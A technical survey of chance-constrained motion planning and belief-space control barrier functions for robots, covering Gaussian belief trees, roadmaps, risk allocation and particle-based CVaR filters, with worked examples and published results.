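A search over possible futures grows so fast mainly because it branches on every reading the robot might receive. If the belief is Gaussian and the motion and sensor models are linear, a planner can skip those branches, because it can predict the covariance along a candidate path without knowing the readings. For the ten-step tree described earlier, with three actions per step, this cuts the lowest level from more than 500 billion beliefs to 59,049.

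The risk limit also becomes easier to check. The planner widens each obstacle by z standard deviations and looks for a path that keeps the mean outside the widened obstacles. *Gaussian Belief Trees for Chance Constrained Asymptotically Optimal Motion Planning* (Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian, 2022) describes a drone searching under a forest canopy, where GPS works better in some places than in others. The planner can predict the spread along the direct route and along a longer route with better reception, and check which fits between the trees. Planning a long detour past a landmark takes only a little more computing than planning a short path.

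### Predicting the spread along a path

While it follows the plan, the robot runs a Kalman filter and steers its estimated position back towards the planned one. Its true position can therefore differ from the plan for two reasons. The filter's estimate may be wrong, with covariance Σ, and the estimate itself may have drifted off the planned path, with covariance Λ. Before departure the planner knows neither error, so it has to allow for the sum Σ + Λ. Bry and Roy (2011), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Belief Trees for Motion Planning Under Uncertainty*, introduced the recursion that most later planners use for the two parts:

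```
Σ⁻ = A Σ Aᵀ + Q
L  = Σ⁻ Cᵀ (C Σ⁻ Cᵀ + R)⁻¹
Σ  ← Σ⁻ − L C Σ⁻
Λ  ← (A − BK) Λ (A − BK)ᵀ + L C Σ⁻
```

A and B describe the motion, Q the slip, C the sensor and R its noise. K sets how strongly the robot corrects its course. The third line subtracts L C Σ⁻ from Σ and the fourth adds the same amount to Λ, so a reading leaves the total spread unchanged. It turns unknown error into known error, which the robot can then correct by steering.

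Suppose a robot's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.6 m, and it takes one reading that is accurate to 0.1 m. After that it corrects half of its estimated error at each step, while slip adds 0.1 m per step and no more readings arrive:

| Moment | Error of the estimate (√Σ) | Drift of the estimate (√Λ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | 0.60 m | 0 | 0.60 m |
| Just after it | 0.10 m | 0.59 m | 0.60 m |
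| One step later | 0.14 m | 0.30 m | 0.33 m |
| Two steps later | 0.17 m | 0.15 m | 0.23 m |
| Three steps later | 0.20 m | 0.07 m | 0.21 m |
| Four steps later | 0.22 m | 0.04 m | 0.23 m |

The best time to enter a narrow gap is about three steps after the reading. A planner that uses only Σ would send the robot in at the reading, when it has located itself but has not yet returned to its path.

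The total describes all possible runs together, so a limit on it bounds the risk averaged over readings. If a wall stands 1.4 m from the planned path, the probability that the robot is beyond it just after the reading is 1 per cent. But in just under one run in a hundred, the reading will put the estimate at or past the wall, and in those runs the robot's belief gives a risk of 50 per cent or more. Zhitnikov and Indelman's rule, which tests every belief separately, would reject this plan.

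### Roadmaps and trees

The first planners of this kind adapted the ordinary roadmap, a graph of collision-free positions joined by short paths. In Prentice and Roy's *The Belief Roadmap*, the planner predicts the covariance along each edge of the graph. The difficulty is that two routes can arrive at the same node with different covariances, so a naive planner has to run the filter along the edge again for each of them. Prentice and Roy avoid this by factoring the covariance. In one dimension, if slip adds a variance q and a sensor supplies a precision r, one step changes the variance v to

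```
v′ = (v + q) / (r·v + 1 + r·q)
```

which is one linear expression in v divided by another. Feeding the result into the next step gives a fraction of the same form. An edge of a hundred steps therefore reduces to four numbers, which the planner computes once and applies to any starting variance. With several state variables, matrices take the place of the four numbers.

Bry and Roy's belief trees deal with the same difficulty while the graph is still growing. They have to keep more than one route to a node, because a short route that arrives with a wide belief and a long route that arrives with a narrow one may both turn out to be useful. Ho and colleagues describe that planner as asymptotically optimal, meaning that it gets arbitrarily close to the best path given enough time, but slow, because it enumerates all the possible levels of uncertainty. Their own Gaussian belief trees are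 up to 50 times faster. The planner repeats these steps until its time runs out:

1. Draw a random target belief, with both a mean and a covariance. Some of the time, make the covariance deliberately small.
2. Find the belief in the tree that is closest to the target. In one dimension the distance is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², so a difference in width counts as much as a difference in position.
3. Apply a random command for a random time from that belief, and predict Σ and Λ along the way.
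4. Discard the new edge if the probability of collision breaks the limit.
5. Otherwise add it to the tree, and prune beliefs that a cheaper route has made unnecessary.

The planner returns the lowest-cost path that ends in the goal region with the required probability. The small covariances in the first step pull the tree towards places where the robot can see well, although no step uses landmarks explicitly. The third step needs random commands because, even for a linear robot, there may be no command that turns one given covariance into another. For the same reason, the method cannot use RRT\*, a popular planner that improves its tree by connecting pairs of nodes exactly.

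### Dividing the risk budget

A path usually passes several obstacles over many time steps, and the exact probability of hitting any of them is hard to compute. By Boole's inequality, that probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of hitting each obstacle at each time step. A planner can therefore give each obstacle at each time step a share of the risk budget, and the whole path stays within the budget if no collision probability exceeds its share. Blackmore, Ono and Williams developed this idea, known as risk allocation, in their 2011 work on path planning among obstacles.

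Whether a path exists can depend on how the planner divides the budget. Suppose a path has ten steps, a total budget of 1 per cent, a spread of 0.3 m throughout and one wall to avoid at each step. At one step the robot goes through a doorway with 0.75 m of clearance.

| Division | Share for the doorway step | Clearance needed there | Share for each other step | Clearance needed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
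| Equal | 0.1% | 0.93 m | 0.1% | 0.93 m |
| Unequal | 0.7% | 0.74 m | 0.033% | 1.02 m |

The unequal division lets the robot use the doorway, which the equal division rules out, but the robot has to keep 9 cm farther from the wall at the other nine steps. A planner can find a division like this by starting with equal shares, planning a path, moving budget from the steps with room to spare to the steps without any, and planning again.

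Dividing a risk budget among time steps gives a guarantee for the whole mission, at least at the listed steps, but it becomes strict on a long path. In the same example, dividing 1 per cent equally among 1,000 steps requires 1.28 m of clearance. Ho and colleagues avoid this by applying the full limit at each time step, so their guarantee covers each step separately rather than the whole mission. The 2026 planners described below do the same. According to *Optimal Sampling-based Motion Planning in Gaussian Belief Space for Minimum Sensing Navigation* (2023), extensions to nonlinear robots, non-Gaussian noise and joint limits over several events can require heavy computation and may scale badly.

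### Feedback roadmaps and replanning

In a tree, every predicted covariance depends on the starting belief, so a robot that ends up somewhere unexpected has to recompute most of the tree. Feedback-based roadmaps remove this dependence. Each node is a belief with a fixed mean and covariance, and a local controller holds the robot near that mean until its belief matches the node. The robot then starts the next edge from the same belief, whatever readings it received on the way. This lets the planner simulate each edge in advance and store its cost and collision probability, and the graph grows in proportion to the planning distance instead of exponentially.

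The drawback is that the robot must pause at every node. *SLAP* (simultaneous localisation and planning; Agha-mohammadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) removes most of the pauses. At regular intervals, the planner connects the robot's current belief to nearby nodes and picks the connection with the lowest total cost to the goal, checking that this does not lower the probability of success. The robot skips the pauses in open space and stops to localise near narrow passages. In a simulated trip through an office with two tight passages, it paused at about 10 nodes, compared with about 45 for the older method, and finished in 250 seconds instead of 300.

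They also tested planning for localisation in a university building, with a small wheeled robot that used a webcam to detect printed markers on the walls. The robot could enter an office area by the front door, which was closer and wider, or by a half-open back door with more markers on the way. A conventional planner, chosen because it keeps as far as possible from obstacles, sent the robot to the front door, and only 27 of 100 runs avoided a collision. The feedback roadmap sent it to the back door, with a success probability of 88 per cent. Clearance on the map was a poor guide to safety because the robot could not locate itself precisely enough.

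Stored edges also make replanning fast. If the robot finds a door closed, the planner recomputes the collision probabilities of only the next few edges and solves the graph again. In a simulated forest, replanning took 80 milliseconds on average, however far away the goal was. But this planner has no risk budget. It guarantees only that, if the map doesn't change, the robot is at least as likely to succeed as with the older roadmap.

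### Between the time steps

Most belief trees check the risk only at discrete moments, usually when a measurement arrives. Between measurements the robot keeps moving and its belief widens, so a planner that checks only right after each correction does so when the belief is narrowest.

Mazouz, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning*, replace the step-by-step prediction with differential equations. Between readings the two covariances follow

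```
dΣ/dt = A Σ + Σ Aᵀ + G Q Gᵀ
dΛ/dt = (A − BK) Λ + Λ (A − BK)ᵀ
```

where G describes how the disturbance enters the motion. At each reading, L C Σ⁻ moves from Σ to Λ as before. The planner then tests many points along each edge and rejects it if the safety margin is shrinking too fast for its size, a condition taken from barrier functions on the belief.

Part of the risk budget covers the chance that the motors cannot carry out a command. The correction K(x̂ − x̌) depends on an estimate the planner does not know in advance, so the command is random too, with covariance KΛKᵀ. In the earlier example, the first correction after the reading has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If the robot can move at most 0.5 m sideways in a step, it will fall short of the full correction in about 9 per cent of runs, and the predicted spread will be too small.

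Mazouz and colleagues generated 100 plans for each map and tested them in 5,000 simulated rounds, with a limit of 10 per cent at each moment. For trees grown with RRT, the basic random-tree planner, the results were:

| Map | Reached the goal without collision: continuous | Discrete | Met the chance constraint: continuous | Discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
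| 5 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 6 (hardest) | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

A second tree planner gave almost the same figures. The extra checks took little time. On the hardest map, with the simpler of the two robot models, the continuous version took 8.3 seconds to plan with RRT and the discrete version took 9.0, although the discrete version was faster on several other maps.

A gap this large suggests that the discrete planner was missing whole obstacles as well as underestimating the spread. Maps are 50 units wide, and the main benchmark allows speeds of 10 units a second along each axis. If the checks were half a second apart, a robot could move 5 units between them and pass through a thin wall. Shorter steps would fix some of this, but Mazouz and colleagues point out that they make planning much slower. Their own check is exact only at the points it tests, though the error between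 points shrinks as the points get closer together. In all the tests, the robot measures its full state with the same accuracy everywhere, so it never has to detour to localise.

### Narrowing the belief first

Even with only a few state variables, a Gaussian belief has dozens of dimensions, and random samples cover such a space poorly. *PRISM* (Rose, Jewison and How, 2026) handles the covariance and the mean separately at first. The planner holds the robot near one spot and reduces its covariance to a fixed small value, in stages that respect the motors' limits. It then widens the obstacles once, by the margin that this covariance requires, and plans an ordinary path for the mean through the remaining space. Finally, it shortens the path by adjusting the mean and covariance together.

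Because the second stage is ordinary geometry, the planner can cover the free space completely with overlapping convex regions, without random samples. Rose and colleagues prove that the planner always finds a path when the robot starts and ends at rest, the starting spread has room to shrink without touching an obstacle, the target spread is not too small, and the widened obstacles leave the free space connected.

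Rose and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated quadrotor, with a 1 per cent limit on the chance of violating each constraint at each step. In an office with narrow corridors, PRISM built a map of 21 nodes in less than a minute, while RRT\* took 8 to 11 hours to add 2,000 nodes. In an environment with scattered obstacles, they measured coverage, the share of starting beliefs from which a planner finds a path. PRISM covered 97 to 100 per cent of the hardest set, in which the quadrotor starts in motion with a widely spread belief. No other method covered more than 45 per cent.

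The model in *PRISM* has motion noise but no sensor. The robot's feedback uses its true state, so the covariance describes how far the robot might stray from the plan, not how well it knows its position. In the terms used above, Σ is zero and all the spread is Λ. The robot can therefore shrink the covariance while staying in one place. A robot that has to localise may need to travel to a landmark first. In that case the path of the mean determines how far the covariance can shrink, so the two stages can no longer be solved separately.

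### Capping uncertainty, and fixes that do not arrive

A simpler approach is to limit the uncertainty itself. Mundane, Mishra and PB (2026), in *Optimal Path Planning with Localization constraints*, plan paths for a drone without GPS that can correct its position estimate only near mobile-phone masts. They use A\*, a standard method for finding the shortest path on a grid. Before accepting an edge, the planner simulates the drone and an extended Kalman filter along it. It rejects the edge if the trace of the position covariance (the sum of the variances along the two axes) ever exceeds a cap.

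On a 100 m square map, the planner found a route of 128.2 m between points 122 m apart in a straight line. Two random planners with the same cap found routes of 133.0 m and 198.3 m. All three rarely succeeded when masts were scarce and almost always succeeded when masts were plentiful.

The cap does not bound the probability of a collision. In that comparison it was 15 m², which allows a standard deviation of 2.7 m along each axis. With that much uncertainty, a 1 per cent risk limit would require 6.4 m of clearance from a flat wall, but the obstacles were only 2 m in radius and the planner did not widen them. The cap also applies in open space, where a wide belief does no harm.

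Mundane and colleagues prove that the path is the shortest one that respects the cap, but in their proof a node is a position together with a belief. Suppose a direct route reaches a junction after 50 m with a trace of 5, a route past a mast reaches it after 60 m with a trace of 1, and the next dark stretch adds 3 to the trace. With a cap of 6, only the longer route can continue. A program that stores one node per position and keeps only the shortest route to it will discard the longer route, and may then report that no path exists. Bry and Roy's trees keep several beliefs at each node for this reason.

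Such planners also assume that if the planned position is within range of a landmark, the robot will get its reading. A robot that has drifted may pass out of range, and then the covariance does not shrink as predicted. Theurkauf, Ahmed and Lahijanian (2025), in *Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Cooperative Localization*, include that possibility in the risk limit. In their problem some robots have no position sensor and can locate themselves only relative to a teammate nearby. At every step of the plan, and for each robot, the planner requires

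```
Pr[hits obstacle] + Pr[hits teammate] + Pr[planned fix out of range] ≤ 1 − p_safe
```

In the tests, each of the three terms has a fixed share of 5 per cent. The planner counts a position fix only if the two robots have at least a 95 per cent chance of being in range.

The last two terms conflict, because the robots must be close enough for a fix but far enough apart not to collide. Suppose the fix works within 3 m, each robot has a radius of 0.25 m, and their relative position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m in every direction. A circle that holds 95 per cent of the probability has a radius of 0.73 m, so the planned distance must lie between 1.23 m and 2.27 m. At a standard deviation of 0.51 m the two limits are equal, and above that no planned distance satisfies both, so the robots have to meet before their uncertainty grows that large.

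A fix also makes the two robots' errors depend on each other, so the planner treats the whole team as one large robot. It found plans for two robots within two minutes, including one in which the robot with a sensor leaves its own route to guide the other. On one map with five robots, favouring samples with all the robots in the same place raised the success rate from 4 to 50 per cent. With seven or more robots, the rate was too low to be useful. As in the other belief trees, the limit on risk applies to an average over readings, so the risk in an unlucky run can exceed it, although Theurkauf and colleagues state that any execution of the plan satisfies the chance constraints.

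### Where a single Gaussian fails

All these methods describe the belief with one mean and one covariance, which fits poorly when the robot could be in one of several separate places. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in the left or the right of two identical rooms 10 m apart, and it knows its position within either room to 0.3 m. The Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is centred on the wall between the rooms, with a standard deviation of 5 m. A 1 per cent risk limit would require 11.6 m of clearance, so the planner would reject every path in both rooms.

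The error can also make a dangerous plan look safe. If a planned move ends on solid floor in the left room but in the middle of a pit 1 m across in the right room, the risk is about 45 per cent. The single Gaussian is so wide that it puts only 5 per cent of its probability on the pit, which is within the 10 per cent limit that Mazouz and colleagues use. An extended Kalman filter may instead converge on one of the rooms, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and half the time it will be the wrong room.

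A related weakness of Platt and colleagues' planner, and of several later ones, is that they assume each future measurement will be the most likely one. Under this assumption the estimate never moves off the planned path, which amounts to setting Λ to zero. In the example with a 0.6 m spread, such a planner would treat a wall 0.23 m away as safe just after the reading, because it would put the risk of being past the wall at 1 per cent. The true probability is about 35 per cent. Three steps later, when the robot has had time to correct its course, a risk that the planner calculates as 1 per cent is actually about 1.5 per cent. The planner therefore underestimates risk most when a hazard is close to the place where the robot localises.

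Ho and colleagues accept that this shortcut works well in many cases but say it gives no safety guarantee. Agha-mohammadi and colleagues add that if the planner also looks only a short way ahead, it can choose actions that are good locally but later lead the robot into a heavily penalized region. Keeping Λ in the calculation corrects the size of the spread, but the plan is still one path with corrections around it. A reading can bring the robot back to that path but cannot make it take a different one, which the robot at the two look-alike junctions needs to do. Replanning after every reading lets that robot choose the right turn once it knows where it is, but the original planner could not take that later choice into account when deciding whether to make a detour for the reading.

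## Barrier functions that act on the belief

Between replans, a gust can push the robot sideways or a wheel can slip, but the robot keeps executing commands whose risk the planner calculated from an older belief. A safety filter on the belief recalculates the risk from the current mean and covariance hundreds of times a second, and it corrects the next command if the robot would otherwise exceed its risk budget.

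The filter works with commands from any source, including a tree search, a stored roadmap, a neural network or a person with a joystick. An engineer can therefore check that the robot respects its risk limit by examining one short program, whichever planner is used. The program also needs little computation because it searches only for the next command. For a quadrotor, that command is four numbers, while the Gaussian belief takes 90 to describe.

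### Value-at-risk as the barrier

In 2023 Vahs and colleagues built such a filter from the chance constraint for a flat wall, m ≥ zσ. Their barrier function is the amount by which the belief satisfies that constraint:

```
h = aᵀμ − b − z · √(aᵀΣa)
```

This number, h, is the value-at-risk of the robot's distance from the wall, meaning that the robot is at least h metres away with probability 1 − δ. If the estimated position is 1 m from the wall, σ is 0.3 m and the risk budget δ is 1 per cent, h is 0.30 m. The belief is safe as long as h is not negative.

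The filter also needs a rule for how the belief changes. Between readings, the covariance follows the equation from the continuous-time belief trees, here dΣ/dt = AΣ + ΣAᵀ + Q, with A the slope of the motion model at the current mean. The mean follows dμ/dt = f(μ) + g(μ)u. Neither equation contains a random term, because Σ already accounts for all the ways the noise might push the robot. The belief therefore behaves like a machine whose state is known exactly, and the ordinary barrier condition applies to it. Differentiating h gives

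```
aᵀ(f(μ) + g(μ)u) − z/(2σ) · aᵀ(dΣ/dt)a ≥ −h
```

The first term is how fast the estimated position moves away from the wall, and the second is how fast the required margin zσ grows. The condition is linear in u, so the ordinary safety filter's quadratic program can enforce it.

Suppose the robot in the example controls its speed directly, and slip adds 0.01 m² to the variance every second. A filter that used only the estimated position would let the robot approach the wall at 1 m/s, while the belief barrier allows 0.26 m/s. When the estimated position is 0.70 m from the wall, h is zero, and the filter makes the robot back away at about 4 cm/s because the belief is still widening and the margin must grow with it.

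Real obstacles are rarely flat, so Vahs and colleagues replace a round obstacle with a flat wall that touches it on the side facing the estimated position. The region behind that wall contains the whole obstacle, so the substitution never understates the risk.

### How a reading can break the limit

When a reading arrives, the belief jumps. The standard deviation at right angles to the wall shrinks by a predictable amount, from σ⁻ to σ⁺, and the estimated position shifts by an unpredictable distance s. The barrier function becomes

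```
h⁺ = h⁻ + z · (σ⁻ − σ⁺) + s
```

with s positive when the shift is away from the wall. The middle term always helps, because a reading never widens a Gaussian belief. The shift is as likely to hurt as to help, and its standard deviation is √(σ⁻² − σ⁺²).

Vahs and colleagues work this out for a drone moving along a line, with a position variance of 0.3 and a sensor variance of 0.1 (taken here to be in square metres). The drone starts exactly at the limit of a 1 per cent risk budget. A sensor reading halves the standard deviation of its position from 0.55 m to 0.27 m, which adds 0.64 m to h. The reading also shifts the estimated position, and this shift has a standard deviation of 0.47 m. About 9 per cent of the time, the shift towards the wall exceeds 0.64 m and the belief leaves the safe set. The probability is lower if the drone starts farther inside the safe set.

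They call such readings outliers, but the sensor is working correctly. Even a perfect sensor would push the belief out of the safe set 1 per cent of the time, because the drone has a 1 per cent chance of being past the wall. A worse sensor does this more often, 36 per cent of the time at a sensor variance of 3, though the belief then leaves by much less.

Immediately after the reading, the risk averaged over all possible readings is still 1 per cent. If the reading lowered the risk, the filter then lets the drone move closer to the wall until the risk is 1 per cent again. If the reading raised the risk, the risk stays above 1 per cent for a while and falls only gradually, as the barrier condition drives the belief back. The average can therefore exceed the budget.

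The repair is to keep the belief inside a smaller safe set, defined by h ≥ γ. To limit the probability of leaving the original set to ε at each reading, the filter needs

```
γ ≥ z_ε · √(σ⁻² − σ⁺²) − z · (σ⁻ − σ⁺)
```

where z_ε is the value of z for a probability of ε. In the drone example with ε at 1 per cent, γ is 0.47 m, and the estimated position has to stay 1.74 m from the wall instead of 1.27 m. This protection has gaps. The limit applies to each reading, so a drone that spent a minute at the edge of the smaller set, with ten readings a second, could expect up to six exits. If a reading leaves the belief between the two sets, the 1 per cent figure does not hold again until the filter has driven it back.

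### Simulated runs and drone flights

Vahs and colleagues compared the filter with two other methods on a simulated wheeled robot that had to pass a round obstacle with a risk budget of 1 per cent. Its position sensor had an error of 0.2 m along each axis and gave ten readings a second. One rival was chance-constrained predictive control, which repeatedly plans 40 steps ahead and carries out the first. The other was a stochastic barrier function, which treats the motion as random and assumes continuous readings and a bound on the estimation error. Each method had 100 runs:

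| Method | Collisions | Belief outside the safe set | Computing time per command | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic barrier | 3 | 6.52% | 0.0008 s | 4.01 s |
| Predictive control | 3 | 0.78% | 0.35 s | 3.35 s |
| Belief barrier, γ = 0 | 1 | 0.42% | 0.0008 s | 4.10 s |
| Belief barrier, ε = 1% | 0 | 0% | 0.0017 s | 4.16 s |

The difference in collisions is weak evidence that one method is safer. If the two were equally safe, a 3 to 0 split would occur in about a quarter of such comparisons. The evidence for a difference in computing time is much stronger. Predictive control was supposed to issue 30 commands a second but took about ten times too long to compute each one. Vahs and colleagues attribute its collisions to moments when the optimisation had no solution and they had to relax the safety constraint. Predictive control reached the goal sooner, with less than half the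 control effort, because it planned ahead.

Vahs and colleagues flew a palm-sized quadrotor in a room with a motion-capture system and added noise to the system's measurements. In the first experiment, the drone flew along a U-shaped corridor where the noise and the rate of the measurements changed from one stretch to the next. With a 5 per cent risk budget, the drone avoided collisions in all 20 flights with the belief barrier, while a barrier function on the estimated position alone did not keep it within the limits.

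In the second experiment the drone had no position fixes and measured only its velocity, with a downward-looking optical sensor. A fan blew on it while a person with a gamepad tried to steer it out of a box-shaped zone. As its uncertainty about its position grew throughout the flight, the filter pushed the drone's estimated position further towards the middle of the zone, just as it makes the robot beside the wall back away. The drone's true position stayed inside the zone.

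### Noise that depends on position

Vahs and colleagues assume that the sensor's noise does not depend on the robot's state. Many sensors do not behave like that. A camera with a trained neural network, for example, makes larger errors in places unlike its training images. Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, model a sensor whose reading is

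```
z = (1 + p) · (true value) + v
```

where p and v are random. If p averages 0.1, the sensor reads 10 per cent too high, and because p varies, the scatter grows with the true value. They replace the extended Kalman filter with a generalised version that corrects for the average error and gives less weight to larger readings. The barrier function stays almost the same.

In the first simulation, a robot on a line had to head towards position 6 without passing 5, with one sensor reading every ten seconds. It got to 4.96 on average with the generalised filter, but stopped at 4.64 with the standard filter because the sensor's bias made it seem closer to the limit than it was. The standard filter was too cautious only because the sensor read high. If the sensor had read 10 per cent low, the robot using the standard filter would have stopped at about 5.5, past the limit.

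In the second simulation a vehicle followed a wavy path between two limits, and its sensor measured only its sideways position. About 14 per cent of runs failed with the standard filter and none failed with the generalised one. With the standard filter, the estimated uncertainty was less than half as large as with the generalised one, although the vehicle's tracking error was ten times larger. The barrier function used that estimate, so the margin it enforced was too small. Walia and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real robot.

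### Clouds of particles

*Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (Vahs and Tumova, 2023) applies the barrier to a particle filter, for beliefs that a single Gaussian fits badly. It stacks the states of all the particles into one vector. With a thousand particles and three state variables each, that vector has 3,000 entries, but the optimization still searches only over the robot's two or three commands.

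They also measure risk differently, using conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average signed distance from the hazard over the worst share α of the belief. The filter keeps CVaR from falling below zero. This is stricter than a chance constraint, which does not depend on how deep inside the hazard the worst cases are. For a Gaussian belief and a 1 per cent limit, it raises the required margin z from 2.33 to 2.67 standard deviations. Walia and colleagues also use CVaR and describe it as equivalent to the chance constraint, but the CVaR constraint implies the chance constraint without being implied by it.

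Because the particles are a sample, they tend to understate the tail. In a test where a Kalman filter gave the exact answer, the CVaR calculated directly from the particles was too optimistic every time with 100 particles and 70 per cent of the time with 1,000. Vahs and Tumova therefore use a statistical lower bound, which moves a share √(ln(1/β)/2N) of the probability to the worst value the distance could take. Here N is the number of particles and β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. In the same test, with β at 5 per cent, the bound was never too optimistic.

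The bound limits how small a risk the filter can handle. With 1,000 particles and β at 5 per cent, the share is 3.9 per cent, which is a fifth of the tail if α is 20 per cent and more than three quarters of it if α is 5 per cent. If α is 1 per cent, the share fills the whole tail when there are fewer than about 15,000 particles, and the filter treats every belief as unsafe. The bound also assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true distribution, which they are not when a particle filter has just copied its good particles several times over.

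In a simulation, a robot that could only measure its distance from a radio antenna, once a second, began with a belief in two separate clusters. It had to get past a forbidden circle. Each controller had 100 runs:

| Controller | Collisions | Average distance from the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier on the average of the particles | 46 | 0.85 |
| Barrier on the most likely particle | 42 | 0.80 |
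| Barrier on a ball around the mean, sized to hold 95% of any distribution | 0 | 2.45 |
| CVaR barrier, α = 20% | 3 | 0.99 |
| CVaR barrier, α = 5% | 0 | 1.20 |

The first two controllers reduce the belief to a single position, and that position is wrong about half the time when the belief has two clusters. The ball is safe but keeps the robot twice as far away as the CVaR barrier does with α at 5 per cent.

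Vahs and Tumova also ran the filter on an ABB wheeled robot. They cut off its laser scanners, so it had to estimate its position from its own motion alone. As the particles spread, the estimated position moved away from the forbidden circle, and most of the particles stayed outside. They had no independent measurement of the robot's true position, so the trial shows that the filter controls the belief but not that the robot stayed outside the circle.

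The particle version has no equivalent of the margin γ. Vahs and Tumova assume that a reading never moves the belief out of the safe set, which they describe as ruling out extreme outliers. But when the particles form separate clusters, an ordinary reading can move it out. Suppose 10 per cent of the particles are 0.5 m inside a forbidden area and the rest are 1 m outside. The worst 20 per cent are on average 0.25 m outside, so the belief counts as safe. If the next reading distinguishes the clusters, there is a 10 per cent chance it will show that the robot is in the forbidden area.

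### An unknown number of moving objects

The belief can also cover things other than the robot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, consider a robot that knows its own position but not how many objects are moving around it. They model the objects as a random finite set, meaning a set whose size and members are both uncertain. Their estimator represents this set by a density over positions and velocities, and the integral of the density over any region is the expected number of objects there.

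If the objects are independent and their number follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that a region is empty is e^−m, where m is the expected number of objects in it. A risk budget of 5 per cent therefore allows m to be at most 0.051 in the unsafe region. The estimator represents the density of objects by particles of equal weight. With four objects and 3,000 particles, each particle stands for 0.0013 of an object, so up to 38 particles may be in the unsafe region. The barrier function leaves out the 38 particles with the smallest safety margins and takes a smoothed minimum of the remaining margins. Between readings the particles move at their estimated velocities, so the robot starts to give way before an approaching object is close.

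To allow for jumps, the filter enforces a stricter limit than the real one. If it enforces 1 per cent and the real limit is 5 per cent, a reading can add 0.041 expected objects to the unsafe region, about 30 particles, without exceeding the real limit. A newly detected object there adds about one expected object, some 24 times as much. Han and colleagues say that control cannot in general make up for such a jump. Their filter also does not ensure that the belief returns to the stricter limit before the next reading.

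In one simulated test, the robot had to keep four moving objects in its field of view. It kept all four in view in all 100 runs with the limit at 1 per cent, and lost at least one in 5 runs with the limit at 20 per cent. Barrier functions that reduced each object to a single estimated position failed in 49 and 31 runs.

In another test, with moving obstacles, the robot collided in at most 1 per cent of runs in each of three scenarios. With a barrier that used only the obstacles' current positions, it collided in 19, 24 and 64 per cent. Most of the improvement probably comes from predicting the obstacles' motion, since raising the risk limit from 5 to 15 per cent made almost no difference. Computing a command took less than 3 milliseconds on average, even with 8,000 particles.

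The real-robot trials used a small underwater vehicle in a water tank, which carried a sonar and got its own position from motion capture. When an obstacle came straight at it, the vehicle moved aside in time, whereas with the barrier that ignored motion it became unsafe. It also kept its distance when an operator steered it towards obstacles at 0.2 m/s. On the vehicle, the program could violate the barrier condition at a high penalty, which ensures that it always finds a command but weakens the safety guarantee.

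### Safe with probability one

Unlike the other versions, the particle filter for localisation moves each particle with its own random noise, so the belief is random even between readings and the ordinary barrier theorem does not apply. Vahs and Tumova instead relied on a theorem for systems with noise. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) had claimed that, when the state is known, adding one term for the noise to the usual barrier condition keeps a system safe with probability one, for all time. Several later methods built on that claim.

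*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a simple counterexample to the claim, from an earlier paper by Clark, that these functions keep a system safe with probability one. A robot sends no commands and drifts at random along a line, and h is its distance from a wall. The condition requires only that the average rate of change of h be at least −h. Here that average is zero, so the condition holds at every point on the safe side, yet the robot eventually reaches the wall. If it starts 1 m away and the noise gives its position a standard deviation of 0.1 m after one second, the probability that it hits the wall within 100 seconds is 32 per cent.

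The proof follows a random path from one crossing of a chosen level to the next and shows that the safety property holds through each stretch. This is an error, because once such a path touches a level, it crosses it infinitely often in any interval immediately afterwards, however short. All the crossing times therefore coincide, and the proof doesn't establish safety after the first crossing.

A different proof by So and colleagues shows that the guarantee does hold for the reciprocal form of barrier function, such as 1/h. It requires the robot to move away from the boundary at roughly σ²/h, where σ² is now the variance that the noise adds to h per second. For the drifting robot that is 0.1 m/s at a distance of 10 cm, 1 m/s at 1 cm and 10 m/s at 1 mm. No motor can supply the required speed all the way to the wall. If the speed grows more slowly, for instance in proportion to 1/√h, the robot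 still has some probability of crashing, even with unlimited motors.

A robot with real motors and unbounded noise can therefore be kept safe only with some probability, usually over a limited time. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) derives a barrier condition that gives such a probability. The next section describes a belief barrier with a finite horizon.

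The flaw affects the particle filter for localisation. The 2023 version of that paper uses the condition that So and colleagues refuted, and a March 2024 revision switched to the reciprocal form. The flaw does not affect the Gaussian belief barriers, whose beliefs follow fixed equations between readings, or the version for moving objects, whose particles move without noise.

Part of the problem remains because the CVaR of a set of particles has a kink wherever two particles swap ranks. The paper therefore needs a theorem for barrier functions with kinks, which Vahs and Tumova (2023) supply in *Non-smooth Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*. The theorem may be true, but their proof has the same gap. It divides the space into smooth pieces and argues from one crossing between pieces to the next, and a noisy path also crosses these borders infinitely often. They cite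 So and colleagues for an alternative proof, but that proof covers only smooth functions.

The effect on the particle filter is probably small in practice, because the particles' separate noises mostly cancel out. With 1,000 particles, α at 20 per cent and the simulation's motion noise, the random part of the CVaR is only about 2 cm in the first second.

### What the filter leaves undone

All these guarantees are pointwise, and the filters use only the present rate of change. In the corridor flights, the drone stopped in front of an obstacle and took 5 to 10 seconds to get around it, because the shorter route was too narrow given its uncertainty. In the two simulated scenarios where Han and colleagues gave the robot a goal, 4 to 8 per cent of runs avoided collision but ran out of time. Vahs and colleagues suggest putting a planner above the filter to prevent this.

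A planner that uses only the estimated position would not solve the localisation problem, even with the barrier filter. The barrier condition covers the time between readings and does not account for the next reading, so it does not favour commands that lead to better sensing spots. At most, the filter can avoid motions that widen the belief quickly.

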